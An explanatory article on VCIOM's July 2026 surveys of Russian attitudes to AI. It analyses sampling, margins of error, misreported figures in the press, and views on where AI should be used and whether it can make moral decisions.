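# VCIOM's July 2026 polls on Russian attitudes toward AI

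## What is VCIOM, and what did it publish about AI in July 2026?

In late July 2026 the Russian Public Opinion Research Center (VCIOM, from its Russian initials), a state-owned polling organisation, published two surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) three days apart, so "VCIOM's July poll on AI" can mean either of them. For one, interviewers telephoned adults across Russia and asked where AI should have a place and whether it will ever be able to make moral decisions; 67% wanted it only in some areas of life. For the other, internet users filled in an online questionnaire, largely about their own use of chatbots and similar services; 64% expected AI to do them personally more good than harm. VCIOM asked different people different questions in each survey, so neither result can be used to confirm or contradict the other.

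VCIOM's name also appears in English as VTsIOM or WCIOM. *Ruling United Russia party's approval rating hits lowest level* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2026) describes it as one of two major state-run pollsters, along with the Public Opinion Foundation (FOM), and Aris (2026), in *More than half of Russians have already decided how they'll vote*, also calls it a state pollster. Both articles are about party politics, a regular subject of VCIOM's polls. In July 2026, it put support for the ruling party, United Russia, at 32.7%. It also polls on everyday life, and the May–June 2026 digest in its journal, *Monitoring of Public Opinion*, covers topics such as job hunting, medicines, diet and online shopping. Its figures call for care because the state owns it and because some people refuse to take part in its polls.

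### The ethics survey

VCIOM published *Ethics of artificial intelligence* on 27 July, based on interviews conducted on 3 July. According to *Survey shows how many Russians think AI content needs a label* (2026), a report by the state news agency RIA Novosti, VCIOM surveyed 1,600 people aged 18 and over by telephone and puts the margin of error at no more than 2.5% at a 95% confidence level.

The survey was part of VCIOM-Sputnik, VCIOM's daily telephone poll. According to Smak, Karpova and colleagues (2026) in *Monitoring of opinions*, the journal digest for May and June, VCIOM starts from the complete list of landline and mobile numbers in use in Russia, divides them into groups and draws numbers at random from each group. Pollsters call this a stratified dual-frame sample, "stratified" because of the groups and "dual-frame" because it covers both kinds of line.

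Press reports and VCIOM's own summary between them cover five subjects:

- **Scope.** 67% chose limited use, meaning AI only in some areas of life. Another 19% wanted it everywhere, and 9% opposed using it at all.
- **Labels.** 77% thought it necessary to mark products, images and decisions that come from AI.
- **Moral decisions.** 6% thought AI can already decide in line with ethical and moral norms, 19% expected it to manage this within five years, and 34% said it never will.
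- **The adviser role.** 82% held that AI may propose options while a person makes the decision.
- **Copyright.** 41% thought that nobody should hold copyright in what AI produces, 22% would give it to the user and 19% to the developer.

The three answers on moral decisions add up to 59%, and RIA Novosti does not account for the other 41%, who may have named a later date or had no opinion. The reported size of the "never" group also varies. It is 34% in RIA's report and in the headline of Vedomosti's *VCIOM: 34% of Russians will not be able to trust AI with moral decisions* (2026), 33% in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *No morals. A third of Russians do not believe AI is capable of ethical decisions* (2026), and "a third" in VCIOM's summary. The difference is unimportant, but 34% is better supported.

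A disagreement over the 82% matters more. RIA presents it as a view about AI in general, while Kozlova (2026), in *VCIOM: a third of Russians do not believe in AI's ability to make ethical decisions*, a report for the technology site iXBT.com, ties it to matters of human life and health. That condition changes what the figure means, because people might well insist on a human decision in a hospital but not mind an automatic one in a warehouse. Kozlova's report does misdate an earlier result on labels (73%) to 2025, while VCIOM dates it to 2024. Still, a journalist is more likely to drop a condition than to invent one, so the narrower reading is safer to quote.

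Only the question's exact wording could settle the matter. None of the press reports discussed here gives the exact questions or the full set of answers, and the digest by Smak and colleagues includes neither of the two AI surveys. VCIOM's web page for each survey has separate tabs for tables, method and data, where readers could look for the wording.

### The neural-network survey

VCIOM's *Neural networks in our life* followed on 30 July. In everyday Russian, "neural network" means a generative AI service, such as a chatbot or an image generator, rather than the computing technique behind it.

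VCIOM ran this survey on 25–27 June, before the other one, but published it second. RIA Novosti's *Survey shows how many Russians used neural networks in the past year* (2026) reports a sample of 3,209 people aged 18 and over and a margin of error of no more than 1.7%, again with 95% probability. They answered over the internet, through VCIOM-Online.

VCIOM-Online is a standing panel of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires. VCIOM recruits them during its daily telephone poll, which calls random mobile numbers. In an open web poll, by contrast, anyone who finds the link can vote, so a keen minority can dominate the result. *Public Opinion Poll (VCIOM Analytical Center)* (2025), the journal's digest for July and August of that year, describes the telephone sample and the panel in much the same way, so the procedure was not new in 2026.

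Among the internet users in the survey, 78% had used a neural network in the past year, up from 73% half a year earlier, and 19% had not. People used Alice AI, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, mostly to find information and get household advice. They used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to write and edit texts, work with data or get a hard subject explained simply. In an open-ended question, 33% named speed and saved time as the main advantage of neural networks, and only 8% named accuracy and the quality of the answers, according to Sankt-Peterburgskie Vedomosti's *Growth in audience and weekly activity*. Non-users mostly said that they had no suitable task (44%) or knew too little about what the technology can do (36%).

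The 64% are respondents who expected the development of AI to bring them personally more benefit than harm over the next three to five years. Another 19% expected more harm. Both shares were the same half a year earlier.

| | Ethics survey | Neural-network survey |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 27 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| Answers collected | 3 July 2026 | 25–27 June 2026 |
| Base | Adults (18 and over) | Internet users (18 and over) |
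| Mode | Telephone interview | Online questionnaire |
| People questioned | 1,600 | 3,209 |
| Stated margin of error | 2.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Main results | 67% want AI only in some areas of life; 34% think it will never make moral decisions | 78% used a neural network in the past year; 64% expect AI to do them more good than harm |

### Base: a percentage of whom?

The main results of the ethics survey are percentages of all adults, while those of the neural-network survey are percentages of internet users, which leaves out anyone who is never online. Journalists often miss this difference. RIA Novosti wrote "almost 80% of Russians" in a headline, though the article itself correctly referred to internet users, and Karpenko (2026), in *Most of Russia's population supports the development of AI*, reported the 64% of internet users as 64% of citizens. People who are never online can hardly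 be regular users of chatbots, so the share of all Russian adults who used a neural network must be lower than 78%.

The base can also change within one survey. RIA reports that 58% of "respondents" use neural networks at least once a week, which sounds like 58% of the whole sample. VCIOM's summary gives the figure as 58% of those who had used a neural network in the past year. RIA's other figures support VCIOM's version. Another 23% use the services one to three times a month and 13% use them less often, which brings the total to 94%. If these were shares of the whole sample, only 6% would be left, but 19% had not used a neural network at all. Weekly users are therefore 58% of the 78% who had used one in the past year, or about 45% of all internet users.

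The same release also reports that 58% of internet users with minimal digital skills had tried a neural network in the past year, which has a different base from the other 58% figure. RIA reports that 71% used Alice AI to search for information, but does not give the base. It is probably people who use Alice, because 71% of the whole sample would mean that nine in ten users of any neural network search with Alice. Without a stated base, these figures are best left out of comparisons with the rest.

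### Weighting

A random sample rarely matches the population exactly. Women may answer the telephone more often than men, or pensioners more often than students. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. If women make up 55% of a country's adults but only 50% of a sample, each woman's answer counts as 55/50 = 1.1 answers and each man's as 45/50 = 0.9, which restores the true proportions.

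Smak and colleagues report that VCIOM weights its data by social and demographic make-up, as in the example, and by chance of selection. Someone with both a landline and a mobile phone can enter the sample through either, so their answer has to count for less. Weighting corrects only the imbalances that a pollster can measure. If people who dislike new technology hang up more often than others of the same age and sex, weighting by age and sex will not make up for their missing answers.

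### Margin of error

Suppose VCIOM had repeated the ethics survey a hundred times on the same day, each time with 1,600 new people picked at random. The results would have scattered around the true figure for all adults. The margin of error is the distance from the true figure within which about 95 of the hundred results would fall. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people it is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

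The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the scatter, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that takes in 95% of the results. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when opinion splits evenly, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Pollsters use that worst case so that one number will do for every question. With 1,600 people it comes to

1.96 × √(0.25/1600) = 1.96 × 0.0125 = 0.0245

or 2.45 percentage points, which VCIOM rounds to 2.5. For the 3,209 people in the neural-network survey the same sum gives 1.73 points, in line with the stated 1.7. Doubling the sample thus trims the margin by less than a third, because *n* stands under a square root.

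The margin of error is smaller for percentages further from 50%. It is about 2.3 points for the 67% who want limited use, so the true share is probably between 65% and 69%. It is about 1.2 points for the 6% who think AI can already make moral decisions. The margin is larger for smaller groups. It is about 4 points for the reasons people gave for not using neural networks, because those answers come from the 19% of the online sample who had not used them, about 610 people.

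The share of respondents who oppose any use of AI went from 11% in 2023 to 9% in 2026. VCIOM calls this share stable, which is right if the 2023 survey also had 1,600 respondents, because the combined sampling error of the two surveys could then produce a gap of about 2.1 points.

VCIOM's stated margins match the formula for a plain random sample almost exactly, so they seem not to account for weighting. Counting some answers more than others has the effect of shrinking the sample, so the real margin is usually somewhat wider. The press reports do not include the weights needed to calculate how much wider.

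The margin of error also covers only the chance variation in who gets sampled. Smak and colleagues warn alongside their own figures that question wording and fieldwork conditions can bias the results too. Polling 10,000 people would shrink the margin to about one point, but a badly worded question would distort the answers just as much.

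## Does the 64% figure mean that Russians support AI development?

No, the 64% are internet users who expect AI to do them personally more good than harm over the next three to five years. People can expect that and still think companies are developing AI too fast, or that the state should leave it alone. Some journalists reported this expectation as support for AI.

### From the question to the headline

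VCIOM words the finding cautiously. Karpenko, writing for Vesti, a state broadcaster's news site, quotes it as saying that 64% of internet users think AI will bring them personally "rather more benefit". The Russian word for "rather" (*skoree*) softens the claim to something like "more likely than not". Another 19% expected more harm. The press reports do not account for the remaining 17%, who presumably expected neither or could not say.

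In the summary at the top of its release, VCIOM dropped the softening word and wrote that 64% are "sure" of the benefit. RIA Novosti repeated "sure" and attributed the view to "Russian users", which readers could take to mean users of neural networks. *VCIOM: Most Russians use neural networks, knowing their specialisation* (Latun, 2026), a report for the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, left out that the benefit was to the respondents themselves. Karpenko's headline says that most of the population supports the development of AI, and the line below it says that 64% of citizens support its spread.

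| Version | Whose view | What they think | Benefit to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCIOM, main text | Internet users | AI will probably do more good | Themselves |
| VCIOM, summary | Internet users | Sure that AI will do more good | Themselves |
| RIA Novosti | "Russian users" | Sure that AI will do more good | Themselves |
| Latun | Respondents | Sure that AI will do more good | Not stated |
| Karpenko, headlines | Population, citizens | Support AI's development or spread | Not stated |

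The quotation from VCIOM below Karpenko's headlines gave the correct result. Sankt-Peterburgskie Vedomosti kept the result intact in one sentence, including the time span, the personal benefit and the word "rather".

The same has happened with other polls. Nechaev (2026), in *Attitude to AI. More than 80% of Russians support its development*, reports a study by Sber, Russia's largest bank, for the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. The same page's browser-tab title refers to more than 80% who "consider AI useful". Someone at the newspaper evidently treated supporting AI's development and considering AI useful as interchangeable.

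### Personal benefit, approval and state promotion

People who expect to benefit personally from AI may still disapprove of its development overall, for example because of what it does to other people. They may also not want the state to promote it through laws and public money.

A person can hold one of these views without the others. An accountant may expect a chatbot to save her an hour a day and still wish nobody had built it, because she fears for her children's jobs. A pensioner who doesn't expect AI to be useful to him may be glad that hospitals have it. And someone who approves of AI may think that the companies selling it should pay for its development without state help.

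VCIOM has measured the expectation of personal benefit at least twice, in June 2026 and half a year before, with 64% each time.

The closest July result to a measure of approval is the ethics survey's question about where AI should have a place. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reports that 67% of adults favor limited use and 19% favor use everywhere. Support is therefore 86% if accepting AI in at least some areas counts, and 19% if only unrestricted use does. The question is also about using AI rather than developing it, so these figures are only a rough guide to approval of AI development.

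VCIOM came closer to measuring general attitudes in a separate comparison survey, *AI that worries (Americans) and inspires (Russians)*, which found more enthusiasm about AI among Russians than among Americans. Enthusiasm is a better guide to approval than whether people expect to benefit personally, but it still doesn't show what they think developers should do.

Neither VCIOM's summaries of the two July surveys nor the press reports discussed here give any result on public support for state promotion of AI. Directly after the poll results, Karpenko mentions that the government had revised its AI bill, moving from strict oversight towards stimulating the industry. A reader who had just seen the headline might conclude that 64% of Russians back that policy. To measure support for it, VCIOM would have to ask about the policy itself, for instance whether the state should spend more on AI, and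 preferably name something that would get less money as a result.

### From internet users to all adults

Karpenko also changed the base, from internet users to citizens. The size of that error depends on how many adults are online.

Let *p* be the share of adults who use the internet. The survey did not reach the remaining 1 − *p*. If 64% of internet users expect to benefit, the share among all adults is between 0.64*p*, if no offline adults expect to benefit, and 0.64*p* + (1 − *p*), if all of them do.

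For *p*, a rough stand-in comes from *The internet has become the norm of life for Russians* (2026), an analysis of official statistics by the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university. In 2025, 92% of Russian households had an internet connection. That is a share of households, and an adult in a connected home may never go online, so the figure for adults could well be different. With *p* = 0.92 the limits are

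0.64 × 0.92 = 0.589

0.589 + 0.08 = 0.669

or 59% and 67%. The same sum puts the share of all adults who expect more harm between 17% and 25%.

The range is as wide as the offline share of the population, here 8 points. If 80% of adults were online, it would run from 51% to 71%. The lower limit stays above 50% as long as more than about 78% of adults are online (0.5/0.64), in which case a majority of all adults expects to benefit even if nobody offline does.

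Both limits are extreme cases. If offline adults expected to benefit half as often as internet users, the share among all adults would be 61%. These estimates assume that VCIOM's online panel answers as internet users in general would, and they leave out sampling error.

"64% of citizens expect AI to benefit them" would therefore have been careless but probably close to correct. "Support" is the more serious mistake, because expecting to benefit from AI is different from approving of its development, whatever the value of *p*.

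### How many people use neural networks?

The neural-network survey gives stronger evidence about what people do. If the earlier sample was about as large, chance could explain a difference of only about 2 points, so the rise from 73% to 78% in the share of internet users who use neural networks is very probably real.

Among those users, the share who used a neural network at least once a week rose from 51% to 58%. These figures are easy to misread because VCIOM's main text gives them right after a sentence about all internet users, without repeating that they cover only this group. As a share of all internet users, weekly use rose from about 37% (51% of 73%) to about 45%.

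VCIOM attributes the growth to both new users and heavier use by existing ones. The figures fit that explanation, with heavier use contributing more. If the user share had risen to 78% but the weekly share among users had stayed at 51%, weekly users would have reached about 40% of internet users. The larger user share therefore accounts for about 3 of the 8 points, and more frequent use for the other 5. The split is approximate because VCIOM's summary does not show how often new users use the services.

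Among internet users with minimal digital skills, 58% had tried a neural network, which VCIOM takes as a sign that the technology has moved beyond a narrow audience. That seems fair, although these people were still able to fill in an online questionnaire, and the figure is 20 points lower than for all internet users.

#### Rossiyskaya Gazeta's figures

Latun misread two lines of VCIOM's summary. VCIOM reports that 58% of users use neural networks "once a week and more often", and gives the 2025 figure, 51%, in brackets. Latun reported that 58% use them once a week and 51% more often, which would add up to 109% of users.

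The other mistake is in the figures for how users see neural networks. VCIOM reports that 33–58% see them as a work tool, 25–39% as a consultant and 22–40% as a personal assistant. It probably gives ranges because the answers differ between services. Latun reported the two ends of the first range as separate results, with 33% for a work tool and 58% for a consultant. It then gave the consultant's range of 25–39% to the personal assistant and left out the assistant's own range. A reader would conclude that far more people see neural networks as a consultant than as a work tool, but VCIOM's range is higher for a work tool.

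It is easy to mix up these results because several of them happen to share a number:

| Figure | What it measures | Base |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Use a neural network at least once a week | Those who used one in the past year |
| 58% | Used a neural network in the past year | Internet users with minimal digital skills |
| 58% | Top of the range for "work tool" | Users of neural networks |
| 19% | Expect AI to do them more harm | Internet users |
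| 19% | Did not use a neural network in the past year | Internet users |
| 19% | Want AI used everywhere | All adults (ethics survey) |

#### Earlier surveys

VCIOM labels its earlier figures "2025" and "half a year ago", which fits a survey that the state news agency TASS reported on 22 December 2025. TASS did not give the 64% figure. It wrote that the "vast majority" of internet-active Russians expected AI to have a beneficial effect on society, while VCIOM's Telegram channel had said only that most people expected more benefit than harm. If VCIOM asked the same question then as in June, it asked about benefit to the respondents themselves rather than to society, and 64% is too small a share to call a "vast majority".

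In the December survey's questions about particular services, ChatGPT led with 38%, ahead of Sber's chatbot GigaChat (21%), DeepSeek (20%) and Alice AI (18%). Asked to choose between a Russian and a foreign neural network, 44% preferred the Russian one and 22% the foreign one. TASS also reports that digital technologies "engage" 92% of internet users. It is unclear what "engage" means here, but the figure cannot be the share who had used a neural network, which VCIOM puts at 73%.

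VCIOM had found much lower use three months before. TASS's *Poll reveals over half of Russian Internet users utilized AI in 2025* (2025) reports that 51% of 1,600 adults questioned in mid-September had used AI in the past year. TASS calls them "internet users" in the headline and "Russian respondents" in the text. The sample size matches VCIOM's daily telephone poll, so the base is probably all adults. (TASS also seems to have swapped two age groups: it calls young people the most active users but gives 81% for those over 34 and 41% for those under 35.)

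The September figure of 51% is a share of all adults and the December figure of 73% is a share of internet users, but this difference cannot explain the whole gap. If 92% of adults were online and nobody offline used AI, the December figure would be about 67% of all adults, still 16 points above September's. Growth of 16 points in three months is hard to believe when use grew by only 5 points in the next half-year. More likely, members of an online panel use AI more than people reached by telephone, or respondents thought of different things when asked about "AI" and "neural networks".

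Other organisations have found even lower use. *Use of the Internet, social networks, messengers, artificial intelligence* (2025), by the independent Russian pollster Levada Center, reports that almost one in five respondents used AI in March 2025. www1.ru's *Almost a third of Russians use AI at least once a month* (2025) cites data from the audience-measurement company Mediascope showing that AI services reached 26% of the population monthly and 5% daily in October 2025. The monthly share was 52% among people aged 12 to 17 and 9% among those over 65. By contrast, VCIOM's frequency figures for June 2026 imply that about 63% of internet users used a neural network at least once a month.

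AI use grew between these dates, and the organisations counted different people and different things. Even so, the estimates vary too widely to treat VCIOM's 78% as a settled figure for the country. The rise from 73% to 78% is more reliable because both figures cover internet users.

### Does using AI make people more optimistic?

The surveys are too imprecise to show that trying AI leaves people's expectations unchanged, even though use rose over the half-year and optimism did not. Suppose that trying a neural network led 30 of every 100 new users to expect a benefit they would not otherwise have expected. The share of users grew by 5 points, so optimism would rise by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. Chance can produce a difference of about 2.3 points between two surveys of this size, so VCIOM could easily have missed an effect that strong.

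Opposite changes may also have cancelled out. Some people may have become hopeful after a useful answer, while others lost patience with mistakes or began to worry about their jobs. People who expect to benefit from AI also have more reason to try it, so many of the newcomers may have been optimists already.

Comparing the same people over time would help show whether individuals grew more hopeful after they started using AI. VCIOM could in principle put the question to the same members of its online panel again, but its summary compares only the totals. The research company ROMIR and the Higher School of Economics did go back to earlier respondents for a study of attitudes to digital technology and AI. ROMIR's *Practice vs. Panic* reports that the study followed 81.2% of the people from the previous round. Researchers with such data would still have to rule out other causes, such as a new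 job that both requires a chatbot and improves a person's outlook. The surest test would be an experiment that gave some non-users access to AI at random and later compared their expectations with those of the rest.

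## Where do Russians want AI used, and where not?

Most Russians want AI used in some areas but not in others. They most readily accept explanations and suggestions from it, and are least willing to involve it in large financial decisions or in running the state. The July ethics survey shows that most people want a limit, but its answer "only in some areas" does not name the areas. The best evidence on specific areas comes from a VCIOM survey on personal finance from August 2026 and several from 2024 on trust, medicine and security.

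### Everywhere, nowhere or only in some areas

VCIOM had put the question about scope to Russians in 2023 as well, and its release gives both sets of results:

| Where should AI be used? | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Only in some areas of life | 67% | 67% |
| Everywhere | 18% | 19% |
| Nowhere | 11% | 9% |
| Remainder | 4% | 5% |

Chance alone could account for every change in the table, although chatbots spread quickly in Russia over those three years. Some people's views may have changed without affecting the results, because only moves to or from one of the extreme answers are counted as changes. Someone who accepted AI only for translation in 2023, and by 2026 also wanted it to read X-rays, would have answered "only in some areas" both times.

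Support for using AI everywhere is 19% overall, but higher among men (24%), among active internet users and among millennials (27–29%), who in VCIOM's scheme are roughly between their mid-twenties and mid-forties. If women make up 55% of adults, about 15% of them support it. In a sample of 1,600, this nine-point gap between the sexes is too large to be due to chance, but the two-point gap between older and younger millennials could be, because each of those groups probably has only a few hundred people.

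The 67% in the middle may agree on little. Their answer covers both people who would bar AI only from nuclear command and people who would allow it only in spam filters. It also suits people who have never thought about the matter, because it commits them to nothing.

### Money

VCIOM has looked most closely at personal finance. Kashevarova (2026), in *Poll: fewer than 10% of Russians are ready to trust important financial decisions to AI*, a report for Vesti, gives the results of a survey of 1,301 adults on 25–26 August, which became public in November. Respondents said what they would be willing to use AI for:

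| Task | Share willing |
|---|---|
| Explaining financial terms and documents | 44% |
| Giving a second opinion on financial decisions | 36% |
| Explaining economic events | 31% |
| Choosing bank products | 23% |
| Planning savings | 19% |
| Keeping track of income and spending | 16% |
| Routine operations, such as paying bills | 15% |
| Paying off debts and planning for retirement | 11% |
| Important decisions, such as property, early loan repayment and investments | 9% |

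The shares add up to 204%, so people could evidently choose several tasks. The margin of error for a sample of this size is at most 2.7 points, which means the order of neighbouring rows, such as 16% and 15%, tells us little. The gap between the top and bottom of the list is far too large to be due to chance.

The 9% figure is ambiguous. Kashevarova's headline is about trusting AI with important decisions, while the text is about turning to AI when making them. Under the second reading, 91% would not ask a chatbot before buying a flat, which is hard to reconcile with the 36% who would like a second opinion on their financial decisions. Perhaps many of those 36% were thinking of smaller sums, or perhaps respondents took the item on important decisions to mean letting AI decide. Either way, the figure does not show that 91% would refuse any help from AI with a large purchase.

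In the same survey, 67% said that they manage their money better than AI would. (This matches the 67% for limited use only by coincidence.) This confidence is an obvious reason not to hand decisions over to AI, but it cannot be the only one. The other 33% did not claim to do better than AI, yet at most 9% of all respondents would turn to it for important decisions. So at least 24% neither claimed to do better than AI nor wanted its help with such decisions, though some of them may have had no opinion on who manages money better.

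VCIOM also grouped people by the role they would give AI in their finances. According to *More than 40% of Russians are not ready to hand financial functions to AI* (2026), by the business news agency Prime, the largest group, at 45%, would not give AI any financial function. Another 22% see it mainly as a source of explanations and second opinions, 15% would use it for budgeting and saving, and 8% would use it mainly to check decisions and recommendations. 7% are ready to take its advice on a wide range of matters, and only 4% are open to broad use, up to letting it exercise some powers entirely on its own.

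Willingness to use AI for important financial decisions was higher among people aged 18 to 29 (17%) and those who rate their financial literacy highly (14%). It reached 21% among both experienced users of neural networks and paying subscribers. Experience may make people more trusting, but people who trust AI are also more likely to pay for it.

Asking AI for advice is much more common than these figures might suggest. Tatar-inform's *65% of Russians consult neural networks about money* (2026) reports a November survey by the bank VTB in which 65% of respondents had asked a neural network for advice about money at least once. VTB's 1,500 respondents were all aged 18 to 65 and lived in cities of more than a million people, so the national share is probably lower. People seem to treat the answers with caution. *More than half of Russians have asked neural networks for advice on personal finance*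 (Bogdanov, 2026) describes a survey in which more than 60% said they had rechecked what AI told them, and almost half then went to a specialist.

### Trust, medicine and security in 2024

On 4 October 2024 VCIOM asked 1,600 adults by telephone about trust in AI in different areas. Virtual assistants such as chatbots and smart speakers came first with 44%, followed by creative work (42%) and robotics (40%). The economy, the social sphere and military affairs were more than 20 points lower, at 19% each, followed by security (18%) and public administration (13%).

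TASS's *To trust or not to trust* (2024) quotes VCIOM as finding that 44% of Russians have a high level of trust in virtual assistants. Trust in AI in government was less than a third as high. The article's first sentence omits this distinction and gives the 44% as trust in artificial intelligence in general.

VCIOM explains this by saying that people see assistants, creative work and robots as fairly safe and easy to understand, while AI in the other areas influences decisions that affect people's lives. This is plausible, but the survey did not ask people for their reasons, and the two groups overlap, since military robots would belong to both. In the three areas where VCIOM asked about AI's effect, 8% of people saw a positive effect in all three and another 8% saw a negative effect in all three, so here too only a small minority had the same opinion of AI everywhere.

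Interfax's *Over 40% of Russians feel positive about AI in healthcare* (2024) reports a VCIOM poll in which 43% thought AI in diagnosis and treatment recommendations could help improve patients' health. Another 27% expected no effect, 12% thought it would be of no use to patients and 18% were undecided. Men were more hopeful than women (47% against 40%), as in the July 2026 question about scope. Respondents under 24 were the most hopeful group, at 57%, but also one of the two most pessimistic, at 16%. Only 27% of them expected no effect or were undecided, compared with 45% of all respondents.

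VCIOM asked Russians how they would feel if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment, a question it borrowed from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. According to a report on bizon.ru, 49% said they would be uncomfortable and 40% said they would be comfortable.

Answers about AI in security varied with the question. Only 18% trusted AI in security in October 2024, but in VCIOM's survey of 1,601 adults a month later, on 21–24 November, 81% named video surveillance as a key area for AI and 73% named robotics. TASS's *Over half of Russians trust AI technologies, survey shows* does not make clear whether respondents meant that AI belongs in surveillance or only that it is used there. People who see cameras every day may well name surveillance without approving of it. They may also accept AI for spotting a face in a crowd but not trust it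 to decide what happens next.

In that survey, 52% said they trusted AI technologies in general, a higher share than trusted them in any single area in October. The questions differed, so this is not evidence that trust rose between the two surveys. The 38% who did not trust AI cited failures and errors (28%), the possibility of AI getting out of human control (26%) and malicious use (23%). Respondents also thought the state should support AI development, but they were not ready to leave final decisions to AI.

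### Adviser or decision-maker?

Most respondents to the ethics survey also wanted to limit AI's authority, with 82% accepting it only as an adviser. This question was separate from the one about scope, so someone could want AI in every hospital and still insist that a doctor sign every prescription.

It is still unclear whether that question covered all decisions, as RIA Novosti reports, or only those about life and health, as Kozlova reports. The opening of VCIOM's release gives the general version, but it is a two-sentence summary without figures, and an editor could easily have left out the condition. VCIOM expert Oleg Mavrin's comment fits the narrower version better. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, he said that the majority insists on a human having the last word where mistakes have especially serious consequences. The narrower version therefore remains more likely.

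Other surveys suggest that a general question would have produced a large majority too. In August 2021, before chatbots became popular, the Higher School of Economics (HSE) asked 2,007 adults in 43 regions whether a person or an AI system should make the final decision on civil issues in the future. Its examples were public service and tax websites and the automatic grading of students. Although none of these is a matter of life and death, 85% chose a person. However, the wording left little room for compromise, since respondents could not, for example, choose automatic decisions with a right of appeal to an official.

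Sber and the internet company Rambler&Co gave respondents more choices in a newer survey about using AI in important matters such as medicine or finance, according to Prime's *Survey shows how many Russians think AI should give advice* (2026). Among respondents, 80% wanted AI to help but not decide, 13% would give it simple tasks and leave complex ones to people, and 2% would let it decide by itself if its reliability had been tested. Sber sells a chatbot, GigaChat, so it presumably would have preferred a figure higher than 2%.

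A rough upper limit for the ethics survey is not much higher. If the 9% who oppose any use of AI also rejected the adviser role, which would be consistent of them, then

100% − 82% − 9% = 9%

remain. Those 9% include everyone who would let AI decide and everyone who had no opinion. The limit would be higher if some opponents of AI chose the adviser role as the least bad answer, but it could not exceed 18%.

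"Adviser" can describe very different uses of AI. A doctor might look at an AI system's suggestion after reaching a diagnosis, or simply approve whatever the system suggests. The 49% who would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI were reacting to a situation in which a person still makes the decision, at least formally. Many people who accept AI as an adviser in principle may therefore want it to have rather little influence.

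### Stakes, reversibility and privacy

How much is at stake may explain some of these answers. The finance survey seems to fit, since willingness to use AI falls from 44% for explaining a term to 9% for decisions such as buying property. A wrong explanation does little harm, and the user can look the term up elsewhere, whereas a bad mortgage can take decades to pay off.

Keeping track of income and spending fits less well. Little can go wrong, and the user can correct mistakes afterwards, yet only 16% would use AI for it, about as many as would let AI pay their bills. Privacy is a likely reason. According to Kashevarova, 54% would give AI additional personal information for more accurate recommendations, but only 15% would disclose how money moves through their accounts. AI needs that information to track a household's income and spending, but it can explain what an annuity is without any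 personal information.

VTB also surveyed people about humanoid robots in bank branches. *Without human involvement* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that 74% would take information about deposits from a robot, 61% would report fraud to one and 57% would open an account or order a card with its help. However, 34% would not trust a robot to process a loan or mortgage, and 47% would not want it to handle a complaint. More people objected to the robot handling complaints even though a mortgage usually involves far more money. This may be because a customer with a complaint wants someone to listen and perhaps make an exception, which people may not expect of a machine. Most respondents would report fraud to a robot, although fraud is urgent and can involve large sums, possibly because the robot only has to pass the report on.

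People also seem less willing to use AI for personal matters. The online retailer Ozon asked which subjects people keep away from AI, and Shafirko (2026), in *Analysts reveal how many Russians use AI every day*, reports 35% for personal and life matters, 34% for health, and 33% each for relationships and family and for large purchases and finance. These shares are too close to show whether intimacy or money puts people off more. VCIOM's comparison survey of Russian and American attitudes likewise found lower acceptance in sensitive areas, with love, faith and government among those where people refuse AI. Government, which also came last in the 2024 survey on trust, is not an intimate subject. Like a mortgage decision or a diagnosis, though, it gives someone power over the outcome for another person.

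The answers depend more on how much authority AI would have than on the subject. On money alone, willingness ranges from 44% to 9% depending on what AI would do. However, the effects of subject and task are hard to separate across different surveys, because people may picture a chatbot giving tips when asked about creative work and a machine issuing orders when asked about the army.

The evidence on reversibility is the weakest. In the finance survey, the decisions with the most at stake are mostly also the hardest to undo, so either the stakes or the difficulty of undoing them could explain the low figures. The survey by Sber and Rambler&Co offers indirect evidence. More than a third of respondents said being able to reach a human specialist at any moment would increase their trust. That was the most popular answer, ahead of explanations of AI's reasoning (a quarter) and published results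 of independent tests (24%). A specialist can correct a mistake, which would matter to people who worry about being stuck with a bad decision, but some respondents may simply prefer talking to a person. To test whether reversibility itself matters, VCIOM could describe the same loan decision by AI to two random halves of a sample and tell only one half that the customer can cancel the loan within two weeks free of charge.

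## What does it mean that a third think AI will never make moral decisions?

About a third of Russian adults predict that AI will never be able to make decisions in line with ethical and moral norms. VCIOM asked them what AI will be capable of, but some journalists reported the answers as a refusal to trust AI. These are different opinions, since people can think AI capable of a moral decision and still want a person to make it. The forecast also doesn't reliably predict how people would react to particular advice. In several experiments, people rated advice from AI above advice from other people.

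### How the answers divide

RIA Novosti reports three shares, which leave 41% of adults unaccounted for:

| When will AI be able to decide in line with ethical and moral norms? | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| It already can | 6% |
| Within five years | 19% |
| Never | 34% |
| Not reported | 41% |

The 34% who think AI will never make moral decisions outnumber the 25% who think it already can or will within five years. Chance could produce a gap of about 4 points between two answers to the same question, so this 9-point lead is probably real. But some of the missing 41% presumably think AI will need more than five years. If they make up more than 9 points, more Russians expect AI to manage moral decisions eventually than rule it out. The share who expect it eventually could be anywhere from 25% to 66%, depending on how many of the 41% named a later date.

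### What counts as a moral decision?

People who say AI will never make moral decisions may have a low opinion of the technology, or they may have a demanding idea of morality. Suppose a hospital program ranks transplant patients and always follows the rules the hospital's doctors wrote. Someone who looks only at the results would say that the program decides in line with moral norms. Someone who thinks a moral decision requires a conscience, or at least some understanding of what it is to die, would say that it doesn't and that no later version will, even though both agree about how the program behaves.

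People also disagree about which norms a decision should follow. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* uses MedEthEx, an early program for giving doctors ethical guidance, to illustrate the difficulty. A medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties applied (respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and picked the right response. The program derived a rule that explained all these verdicts and that it could apply to new cases.

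MedEthEx needed one definite verdict for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole ethical frameworks. At best, the program could approximate the judgement of the person who trained it, and anyone with a different outlook could say it got the cases wrong. A chatbot learns from the writing of many people, but its developers still have to choose which answers to reward.

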